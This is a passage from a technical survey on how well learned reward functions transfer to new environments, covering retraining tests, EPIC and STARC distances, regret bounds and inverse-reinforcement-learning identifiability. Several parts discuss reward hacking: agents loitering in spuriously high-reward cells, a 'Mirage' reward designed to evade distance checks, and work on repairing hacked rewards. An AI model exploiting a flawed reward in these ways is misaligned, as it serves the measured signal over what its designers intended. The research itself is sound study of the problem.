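They then trained new policies in a version of the grid world that always had two goals. The network now gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values otherwise. The policies still scored almost the same as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal earned more than anything else. The same reward would fail completely if the room contained an object that removed every goal, since the agent would head for that object.

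For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one patch of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. The Breakout network relied mostly on the ball. The Seaquest network relied on the score display, which happens to change at the moment the player earns a point. Breakout's display changes one step too late to be useful. Removing the display made the Seaquest network's outputs much noisier but did not change the Breakout network's outputs.

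This suggests that the Breakout reward should transfer better to a game without the display, but the results do not support that. The return of new policies fell by over a third in Breakout, from 141.9 to 90.1, and by about a quarter in Seaquest, from 712 to 540. Part of each drop came from the change to the game, because policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display.

Saliency maps are poor predictors of how well a learned reward transfers because they treat every change in its output as equally important. Rescaling a reward does not affect the best policy, but swapping the values of the best and second-best states can change that policy completely, even though the outputs hardly change.

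Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, compared stretches of behaviour instead of edited images. They learned an AIRL reward for a grid world in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. Their algorithms take part of a run, build an alternative from the same starting state, and show the average reward each version receives. To test these explanations, they used a neural network in place of a human reader. After training on the pairs, the network predicted the rewards of unseen runs better, though not perfectly. Potential shaping could still mislead a reader, because two stretches that end in different states can receive different amounts of shaping.

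### Training new policies on frozen rewards

The retraining test avoids this difficulty by measuring the behaviour a reward produces. Ibarz and colleagues ran it on Atari games in 2018 but gave it only half a page. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues made it the main subject of *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023).

They learned rewards from comparisons by repeating four steps: the current policy produced short stretches of behaviour, a labeller chose one from each pair, the reward network was trained to fit those choices, and the policy trained on the updated reward. The labeller was a program that applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the true reward. When the loop ended, they ran the retraining test.

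On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of data collection. Over 50 rounds, it trained for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 per round. The number of comparisons stayed at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new policies on each.

More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. Anyone who chose among these rewards by the original policy's performance would have picked the ones that gave the worst results in retraining.

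The likely cause is a difference in the comparisons used to train the reward. With 8 million steps, the original policy soon ran well, so most of the stretches it produced showed good running. With 1 million steps, it improved more slowly, and the stretches covered bad, mediocre and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that when few comparisons cover the progress from bad to good behaviour, the reward network overfits to good behaviour and guides an untrained policy poorly. The original policy went through the early stages while the reward was still changing, but a new policy has to go through them with the final reward. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, for example by adding comparisons from the middle stages.

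In a 10-by-10 grid world with a single goal, however, extra training of the original policy did not noticeably harm the new ones. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the original policy either finds the best behaviour each time or fails to explore at all, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

### Averaging several networks

A second grid world shows another way for retraining to fail. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside cells. Single reward networks gave some of those cells spuriously high values, and a new policy could go to one of them and stay there. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but nearly as many earned almost no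 reward.

McKinney and colleagues then trained five networks, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their outputs to get the reward. Every new policy now did at least as well as the original, and the original policies performed about the same as before.

Averaging works here because the networks agree where they have data and make different errors elsewhere. Suppose their errors in 200 unvisited cells are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single network's largest overestimate is then typically about 2.7. Averaging five networks divides the standard deviation by √5, so the largest overestimate falls to about 1.2. If staying in the visited cells is worth 2 more than the average unvisited cell, a single network will probably rate an unvisited cell highest, but the average of the five probably won't.

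An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share, such as a reward for the red poster over the charger.

McKinney and colleagues state that their environments and true rewards were simple. For example, HalfCheetah's true reward is essentially a linear function of the network's inputs. Retraining also fails on more complex tasks, but they do not know whether it fails for the same reason, or whether ensembles and shorter training of the original policy would help there.

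### EPIC

Training a new policy on a learned reward is slow, and the policy's score also depends on how well the reinforcement learning works. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced EPIC, a distance between reward functions that requires no policy training. EPIC removes potential shaping from both rewards, then measures how well they correlate.

To remove the shaping, EPIC replaces each reward R(s,a,s') with

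C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[ γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S') ],

where S, A and S' are independent random states and actions. Suppose someone adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R, and let m be the average of Φ. The four terms change by

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s),
- γ²m − γΦ(s'),
- −γm + Φ(s),
- −γ²m + γm.

These add up to zero, so C(R) is the same with or without the shaping.

EPIC then draws transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution" and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance.

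A small EPIC distance limits the regret, which is the true reward lost by following the learned reward's best policy instead of the true one's:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ).

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K describes how well the coverage distribution matches the two policies, and neither policy may make a transition more than K times as often as it appears in that distribution. The bound holds for any dynamics that meet this condition, which makes it relevant to transfer. But it is loose, since for the five-cell corridor with uniform coverage, K could be as large as 50, and with γ = 0.9 the bound would be 8,000 × ‖R‖ × distance.

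In the maze experiment, the distances predicted the results of retraining well. The table gives average returns over nine runs.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | New policies, original maze | New policies, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
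| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The labels and comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward, so the table does not fairly compare AIRL with learning from comparisons.

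Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called "Mirage" to defeat such measurements. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Experts never go near the spot and random behaviour rarely does, so the measured distance is tiny on transitions from either one. A mixture of the two often gets past the wall and then wanders to the spot, which reveals the difference. Any test of a reward, including retraining, applies only to the transitions that occur during the test.

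Like the retraining test, EPIC needs a true reward for comparison. Michaud and colleagues therefore argue that EPIC alone gives little insight into rewards learned for real tasks.

### STARC

EPIC's formula evaluates rewards on transitions that are impossible in the environment, such as jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned network's outputs on these transitions are inaccurate because it was not trained on them. The paper proposes DARD, a distance that uses more realistic transitions.

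Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further in using the dynamics. They observed that a reward can change without affecting any policy if, for each state and action, its average over the possible next states stays the same. Rewards for impossible transitions therefore do not matter at all. Their method removes these differences along with shaping, for example by computing

c(R)(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,S') + γV(S') − V(s) ],

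where V is the value function of any fixed policy, such as a random one, and S' follows the real dynamics. It then rescales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, the true reward lost by choosing it is at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance,

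where U is a constant for the environment. There is also a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such choice loses a lot. EPIC has no lower bound, and its upper bound depends on the size of the reward instead of the range of possible returns. If a reward contains large numbers but the best and worst policies earn almost the same, EPIC's bound may permit the worst policy.

STARC's guarantee applies only to the dynamics used to calculate the distance. Under the old wiring, the shaped reward that sent the rewired cart to the wrong end of the corridor ranks every policy correctly, so its STARC distance from the true reward is zero. Its EPIC distance is greater than zero because EPIC also considers moves that the old wiring ruled out. Skalse and colleagues recommend evaluating transfer with the new environment's dynamics, which requires access to them.

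In random environments with 32 states, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Estimating the distance in a continuous environment was harder. On a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of about 0.9 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance was 0. For a reward with the opposite sign, they estimated 1.7. The estimates ranked the test rewards in the expected order, but the regret bound is of little use with errors this large.

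Sparse data cause a related problem. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring cells makes fewer than 400. When the data cover so few transitions, EPIC's averages include many that have no recorded reward. They also criticise STARC for needing value functions, which can take almost as much computation as training a policy. Their own distance adds further averages to EPIC's formula so that it works with fewer transitions.

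### Low error and high regret

Engineers often check a reward model by measuring its error on held-out data from the same source as its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that this error can be low even when a policy optimised for the learned reward has high regret.

For example, suppose a machine has three buttons with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. In the data, people press the first two equally often and the third once in 1,000 presses. A learned reward is correct for the first two buttons but assigns 2 to the third. Its average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. A policy that maximises this learned reward always presses the third button, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 1, the highest possible.

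A small average error ε does guarantee low regret if it is small enough compared with p, the rarest button's share of the data. The regret is at most the error on the truly best button plus the error on the button that the learned reward ranks highest, and these errors add up to at most ε/p. With p = 0.001, an average error of 0.0001 limits the regret to 0.1. If the third button accounts for only one press in 100,000, the same average error allows an overestimate of up to 10 on that button, which is too large to guarantee low regret.

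Fluri and colleagues show that a sufficiently low error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions for which regret can still be high.

For tasks with many steps, a similar calculation limits the regret to 2Kε/(1 − γ), where K is now chosen so that neither the new policy nor the truly best one visits any state-action pair more than K times as often as the data do. K is large or infinite if the reward was learned only from good demonstrations and the new policy performs poorly at first. This agrees with the HalfCheetah results, though it does not prove McKinney and colleagues' explanation.

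Keeping the new policy close to the one that produced the data limits K on the new policy's side. A common method multiplies the old probability of each action by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. In the button example, the new policy presses the third button about 1% of the time with β = 0.5, and 98% of the time with β = 0.1, which allows more optimisation. Fluri and colleagues show that high regret can persist with this kind of regularisation. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) derives regret bounds for policies of this form and evaluates reward models by the value of the resulting policy rather than by prediction error alone.

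Another option is to reweight the data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's behaviour, and proves an error bound for the weighted method. Weighting cannot supply information about behaviour absent from the data.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, ran the retraining test on rewards learned from real ship voyages. They used 3,186 voyages by 202 vessels in the Canadian Arctic and divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells. They froze each reward, trained new agents on it with PPO, and counted how often the agents reached the destination on held-out voyages.

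| Frozen reward | Voyages on which new agents reached the destination, mean of 3 runs |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 8.9% |
| Maximum entropy, linear | 17.5% |
| AIRL variant without a separate shaping term | 59.1% |
| GAIL's discriminator | 61.7% |
| AIRL with a separate state-only reward | 80.9% |

AIRL's separation of reward from shaping helped, even though the new agents faced the same dynamics as the ships. GAIL's frozen discriminator was also useful, though its results varied widely between runs. In theory, the discriminator should become constant once the policy matches the demonstrations, but it may have stayed informative because training stopped before then.

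The linear reward's success rate peaked at 38.5%, then fell to 17.5% as the agents learned to loiter in high-reward areas instead of finishing the voyage. But the same reward gave the most realistic routes when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues computed whole routes directly from the rewards, without training an agent by trial and error. The AIRL variant predicted the ships' next moves better, but its routes were at least 12 times too long.

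One AIRL variant, which adapts its reward to each vessel, learned a much better reward than its original policy suggested. That policy reached only 4.2% of destinations, but new agents trained on the frozen reward reached 59.2%. The original policy's performance, whether good or bad, is therefore an unreliable guide to the quality of the reward. Because the ships' true reward is unknown, the test measures only how often agents arrived, not whether they took sensible risks with the ice.

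A reward that passes the test at first can also fail when policies train on it for longer. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from flawed hand-written rewards and learned corrections from simulated comparisons. When they applied McKinney and colleagues' test with new random seeds, the new policies performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. With much longer training, the pandemic policy improved, but the glucose policy got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for only as many steps as the repair process used. This is practical when reusing a reward with the same algorithm, but gives little assurance that the reward will work with a more powerful one.

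*IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward used to train a language model, then trains a new model on the reconstruction. The new model achieved 96–99% of the original's improvement in true reward. Both training runs started from the same model and used identical conditions, so the experiment does not test whether the reconstructed reward transfers to different conditions.

Retraining is still not routine for harder tasks. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains new policies on its rewards in a maze and a simulated kitchen. For two more complex manipulation tasks, it only measures how accurately the rewards distinguish good trajectories from bad ones in a fixed set. A reward could score perfectly on that measure and still overvalue behaviour that is not in the set.

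## What demonstrations can determine about a reward, from 2021

Some failures in the retraining tests came from too little data. For example, some reward networks overvalued cells nobody had visited, which more recordings would have helped correct. More recordings would not rule out the left-button penalty, because it fits any number of recordings from the original corridor. In 2021, Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards remain possible with unlimited recordings, and what other data would narrow them down.

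Economists have the same problem when they predict how people will react to an untried policy, because they need people's real preferences, not just any preferences that fit past behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 model of the Danish car market, where the tax on new cars had long been very high and hardly varied. Its developers inferred drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and used them to predict behaviour under lower taxes.

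Cao and colleagues assume an entropy-regularised demonstrator, who maximises total reward plus λ times the entropy of the choices. The temperature, λ, sets how random those choices are. This demonstrator takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. A demonstrator who always takes the best action reveals much less, because any reward that is positive for the chosen action and zero for the others would explain the behaviour.

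### The rewards that fit one environment

Let V(s) be the value of state s to the demonstrator, including the entropy bonus. The best policy then satisfies

π(a|s) = exp( [ r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s) ] / λ ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

Long recordings are enough to determine π and the transition probabilities, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that replacing V with any function v in this formula gives a reward for which π is the best policy and v is the value function.

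To see why, let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ, where v is any choice and V is the actual value function of the reward computed from it. By the equations, exp g(s) is an average of terms that are each at most exp(γ max g). Therefore max g ≤ γ max g, which is possible only if max g ≤ 0. The same argument shows that min g ≥ 0, so g is zero everywhere and V = v.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. The n missing numbers are the values v(s).

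When v is zero, the reward is λ log π(a|s), which encodes only the demonstrator's policy. Every other reward that fits the demonstrations is this one plus a shaping term averaged over the recorded dynamics. More recordings improve the estimate of π but don't help determine v.

### Separating a liking for an action from a liking for its result

The three-state world from the section on AIRL shows what is missing. "Left" leads from S to A and "right" leads to B, the agent then stays put, and A pays 1 per step. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the log-odds of "left" are

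log π(left|S) − log π(right|S) = u + 0.9d,

where u is how much more the demonstrator likes pressing "left" for its own sake, and d is how much more A is worth than B. In truth u is 0 and d is 10, so the log-odds are 9. Other pairs of numbers also give 9, but they make different predictions for a world where someone has swapped the two actions. After the swap, the log-odds are u − 0.9d.

| What the demonstrator likes | u | d | Log-odds of "left" before the swap | Log-odds of "left" after the swap |
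|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in A | 0 | 10 | 9 | −9 |
| Pressing "left" | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Some of each | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

A second set of recordings, made after the swap, distinguishes between these rows, which recordings from the original world cannot do. The demonstrator's log-odds are now −9, compared with 9 in the original world, so u = (9 + (−9))/2 = 0 and d = (9 − (−9))/(2γ) = 18/1.8 = 10. Since the agent stays in A or B for ever, a difference of 10 in value means a difference of 1 in reward per step.

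A less patient demonstrator would also let us distinguish the two rewards. With γ = 0.5, A is worth only 2 more than B, so someone who likes A has log-odds of 0.5 × 2 = 1, while someone who likes the button still has log-odds of 9. Cao and colleagues prove that changing either the dynamics or the discount factor can determine the reward up to a constant.

This requires knowing both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested pairs of discount factors for two demonstrators in a toy problem, in steps of 0.01. For every pair, it found a reward that reproduced both demonstrators' policies, but about 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

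Like a second environment, a deadline can help determine the reward. With one step left, the demonstrator in S has nothing to gain from reaching A, so the log-odds equal u, which is 0. With two steps left, they are u + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied problems of this kind with deterministic dynamics, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random dynamics. In the deterministic case, if the starting state can lead back to itself in one step and every other state is at most d steps away, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. This result requires that the reward not change over time and that the researchers know the final state's reward. On Gleave and Toyer's chessboard, no deadline is long enough, because returning to a square always takes an even number of steps.

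### When two environments are enough

The calculation above was easy because A and B worked the same way before and after the swap, so d did not change. Usually the two environments have different value functions, and both are unknown. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes failure in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, and the change is not just a constant, recordings from the two environments cannot be used to distinguish the original reward from the changed one.

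Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. Put I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, and stack the results for all the actions. The recordings determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

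rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1.

The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value. Its rank is at most 2|S| − 1, because adding a constant to every reward does not change behaviour.

The three-state world fails this test because its rank is 4, not the required 5. The two sets of recordings determine the rewards in A and B up to a shared constant, but not a bonus for being in S, which the agent collects once whichever way it goes. AIRL had the same limitation. A third set of recordings, made in a world where "left" does nothing in S and "right" leads to A, would determine the bonus, since a demonstrator who liked S would linger there.

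Rewards learned from two environments that fail the test can still transfer to a third. Rolland and colleagues also prove that every reward compatible with the two environments trains an optimal policy in the third exactly when a demonstrator there would add no information about the reward. This means that adding the third environment must raise the matrix's rank by exactly the number of states. If the third environment still makes the agent leave S at once, the rank rises from 4 to 7, so transfer works. If the agent can wait in S, the rank rises to 8, and a reward with a spurious bonus for S may keep the agent there.

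Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable that changes independently of the agent's actions, part of the reward stays undetermined however many demonstrators are observed. For example, a delivery robot's state might include the weather. The robot cannot cause sunshine, so its choices cannot show how much reward it gets from sunshine. The resulting error in the learned reward does no harm as long as the variable stays outside the agent's control.

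Their experiments agree. In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states, the rank was always the required 35. An ordinary 100-cell grid also reached its required rank, with either two levels of random noise in the agent's movements or two discount factors. When they added a wind that changed at random, no number of demonstrators could identify the reward. After four demonstrators with different wind patterns, though, further ones added no information, and a policy trained on the learned reward was optimal under a wind pattern that none of them had faced.

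### Restricting the possible rewards

AIRL's theorem needs only one environment because it assumes that the reward depends on the state alone. In the three-state world, this assumption sets u to 0, so log-odds of 9 give d = 10. Cao and colleagues refined the theorem's conditions. All states must be linked, as Fu and colleagues required, and the dynamics must either be deterministic or give each state as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. When the dynamics meet this requirement, linkage is both necessary and sufficient.

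Demonstrations can partly test the state-only assumption. A state-only reward has to satisfy an equation for each action in each state, with only one unknown value per state, so many policies fit no such reward. If the recorded policy is one of these, either the demonstrator cares about actions or the model of the demonstrator is wrong. A policy that fits a state-only reward may still come from a demonstrator who cares about actions. The first row of the table is an example, because the behaviour before the swap is the same in all three rows.

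Assuming that the reward depends on known features is a looser restriction. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, the rank for two levels of variation was 552, below the 799 required. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment was enough to identify the weights exactly. Even without this assumption, the reward transferred to a third, much more volatile environment, because productivity remained outside the firm's control.

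### Why there is no general guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that without some restriction or further data, IRL cannot in general guarantee that a learned reward will transfer to new dynamics or a new discount factor. They consider optimal, entropy-regularised and "Boltzmann-rational" demonstrators, the last of whom choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Their analysis concerns the assumed link between reward and behaviour rather than any particular algorithm, so a better algorithm with the same assumptions and data would have the same limitation.

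They also let the reward depend on the state that an action leads to, which creates a kind of ambiguity that Cao and colleagues' formula leaves out. Suppose a button leads to A or B with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for A and 0 for B. Another gives −1,000 for A and 1,001 for B. Both average 0.5 per press, so both lead to the same choices. If the button is rewired so that it always leads to A, a press gives 1 under the first reward and −1,000 under the second. Rewards with the same average can differ by any amount in this way, so the recordings put no limit on the possible error.

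A reward that fits the demonstrations can produce the wrong behaviour under a new discount factor, even if the dynamics stay the same. In the three-state world, one such reward adds 90 for pressing "right" in S and subtracts 10 for every step in B. With γ = 0.9, going right gains 90 and loses 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 90, so the changes cancel and the demonstrator behaves as before. With γ = 0.8, the loss is only 40. Going right is now worth 50, while going left to A is worth 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 4, so an agent trained on this reward goes to B.

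AIRL's positive theorem is consistent with this result because it makes two assumptions. It requires deterministic dynamics, which excludes the random button, and it allows only rewards for being in a state, which excludes the bonus of 90. Skalse and Abate make neither assumption, and some of the rewards that fit transfer badly. The practical value of AIRL's guarantee therefore depends on whether the demonstrator's actual reward is a function of the state alone.

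The two-environment theorem assumes that r(s,a) is the same in both environments, a restriction that is easy to miss. The cart's reward in the first section, 1 for arriving at the charger, breaks this assumption because pressing right in cell 4 earns 1 before the rewiring and 0 after it. If A's reward in the three-state world were earned on arrival, the log-odds would be 10 and −10, and the calculation would give d as 11.1 instead of 10. Engineers can usually avoid the problem by giving the reward for being in a state rather than for arriving there.

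### Principal angles and limited recordings

Each of these conditions either holds or doesn't, and they all assume that the researchers know the demonstrator's policy exactly. Suppose that, instead of being swapped, the two actions each lead to the wrong place 1% of the time. The log-odds of "left" fall from 9 to 0.9 × 0.98 × 10 = 8.82. This drop of 0.18 is enough in principle to calculate d, since 0.18/0.018 = 10. But an error of 0.1 in either log-odds would shift the answer by 5.6, compared with less than 0.06 for a full swap.

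Errors of this size are hard to avoid, because measuring a preference takes more recordings when the demonstrator is more consistent. At log-odds of 9, the demonstrator presses "right" about once in 8,100 runs, so 1,000 recordings would probably contain no example of it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the rank condition holds but a reward that fits the demonstrations almost perfectly transfers badly. The example has two states, and the true reward is 1 in the second state. In one environment, the agent has no influence over where it goes. In the other, one action in one state has a small effect β, and the rank condition holds for any β above zero. The reversed reward, −1 in the second state, still fits the first environment perfectly and the other almost perfectly.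 In a new environment where the agent does control its movements, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81, on a scale where earning 1 at every step is worth 10.

They therefore replace the rank condition with a measure of degree. For each environment, the reward changes that its recordings cannot reveal form a flat |S|-dimensional space. Two such spaces always share the constant changes, and the rank condition holds exactly when they share nothing else. **Principal angles**, which generalise the angle between two lines or planes, measure how close the spaces come to sharing more. The first angle is always zero because of the constant changes, and the second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

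Suppose each demonstrator's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward. A policy trained on that reward then loses at most

ε = ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ₂/2) )

in any new environment, where η and σ depend on the entropy bonus and the range of possible rewards. Reducing θ₂ from 60° to 6° makes the bound about 90 times weaker.

Another theorem shows that a reward learned from recordings in a single environment transfers approximately to new dynamics if the largest principal angle between the old and new environments is small, which happens when their transition probabilities are close. The new environment should therefore resemble the recorded one, whereas multiple recorded environments should differ from one another.

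Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the idea on a windy grid, with one demonstrator in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased θ₂. The learned rewards then came closer to the true one and transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

The formula is more useful for comparing environments than for predicting losses. With γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and a temperature of 1, the bound for ordinary entropy contains a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants are large and describe the worst case. The theorem assumes that the agent has some chance of visiting every state under every policy.

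### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Engineers sometimes have to choose a policy without access to a second environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide the existing approaches into three groups. Most methods pick one reward compatible with the demonstrations more or less arbitrarily, with no assurance that it is right. Others choose the policy with the smallest loss under the worst-case compatible reward, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over the compatible rewards.

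The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward. With Lazzati and Metelli's method, the engineers therefore only have to find the centroid, the centre of the set of compatible rewards, and train a policy on it. Lazzati and Metelli derive formulas for the centroid under three models of the demonstrator, and an efficient algorithm that estimates it from recordings alone. The new environment may also impose a constraint, such as a limit on cost.

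The set of compatible rewards is infinite, so someone has to decide where to cut it off and how to weight the rewards that remain. In the three-state world, different cutoffs give different predictions from the same recordings. Averaging evenly over values of u from 0 to 9 gives u = 4.5 and d = 5, and the agent has no preference between the buttons after the swap. Averaging evenly over values from 0 to 6 gives u = 3 and d = 6.7, and the agent prefers "right" by log-odds of 3.

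A common choice gives equal weight to every reward whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies, because they are optimal for a larger share of those rewards. For example, a patient agent with a random reward will tend to prefer a junction to a dead end, since it can choose the best of several onward routes. Their own weighting makes every policy equally likely in advance. This removes one source of bias, but a centroid is still an average of different rewards and may be far from the demonstrator's own.

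### Learning the reward and the new policy together

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the error that arises after researchers have settled which reward they want. Researchers usually estimate the reward from the source environment, then freeze it and train a policy for the target environment. Any error in the estimated reward therefore carries directly into the policy training.

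Their coupled method solves the equations for both environments as one problem. In each environment, the values must satisfy a Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The method penalises violations of either equation. While solving for the target, it can still adjust its estimate for the source, and this adjustment cancels the direct effect of small source errors on the target equation. The remaining effect is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so an error of 0.1 would contribute on the order of 0.01. The limited samples of both environments' dynamics still introduce random error.

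With unlimited data, both procedures give the same answer, so coupling does not reduce the ambiguity in the reward. Hao and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming an anchor, which fixes the average reward of the actions in each state. Economists use similar conventions, such as setting the reward of one option to zero. The choice of anchor strongly affects transfer. In the three-state world, suppose the anchor makes the average reward zero in every state. A and B then have the same reward, d is 0, and the inferred reward is for pressing "left". After the swap, the new agent goes to B. An anchor that sets the average reward to 1 in A and 0 in B leads it to A, but researchers would need to know which state the demonstrator prefers to choose that anchor.

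Hao and colleagues compared the two procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment, and the results agreed with their theory. The theory assumes that the demonstrator is entropy-regularised with a known temperature and discount factor. The source recordings must also cover the states and actions that the best target policy would visit, which the two-step procedure does not require in the same form. A hospital might not meet this coverage condition if its patients differ greatly from those in the recordings.

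### Choosing where to record next

If engineers can easily change the environment, they can choose the one whose demonstrations will be most informative. Cao and colleagues note that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied a version of this in 2016 and showed that demonstrations from suitably chosen environments identify a state-only reward up to scale and a constant. Villin and colleagues have since proved how fast the transfer error falls as the number of demonstrations grows.

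In each round, their learner picks one environment from a fixed list and observes a demonstrator there. It first takes the environments in turn until it has a reliable initial estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much small changes in the reward would affect the best policy in each environment. If both buttons in S led to A, changing A's reward would not affect the best policy, so demonstrations from that environment would carry no information about that reward. The learner picks the environment that is most informative about the parts of the reward whose estimates are least certain.

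After this first phase, the worst loss across the listed environments falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, so doubling the demonstrations halves the bound. The error in the reward estimate falls more slowly, at about 1/√n, but when this error is small, the loss depends on its square. The length of the list affects only the first phase. For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has an extra term for parts of the reward that none of the listed environments can reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce this term.

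In one experiment, the researchers gave each method 100 demonstrations from sets of 10 random environments with 20 states, then tested it in 1,000 new environments. In one kind of set, all the environments differed from each other about equally, while the other kind mixed near-duplicates with unusual environments.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly varied set | Worst loss × 100, unevenly varied set |
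|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME, imitation of demonstrators in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

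Learning a reward from one environment did worse than copying the actions. Russell's argument for IRL would suggest the opposite, but the result fits the theory, since a single environment leaves much of the reward undetermined. In the evenly varied sets, most of the improvement came from recording in several environments, and choosing them carefully made little difference. Careful choice did cut the loss by about a third in the unevenly varied sets, where using each environment in turn wastes recordings on near-duplicates.

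Active choice helped more in a set of 100 random mazes, where it needed only 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. This result is for the version without a first phase, which the theorem does not cover. The version with the guarantee caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues had set its first phase to a third of the budget, and they conclude that this was too cautious.

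The learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. Because it could not reach a goal, the demonstrator wandered evenly through the open cells, which showed that no open cell was more rewarding than another.

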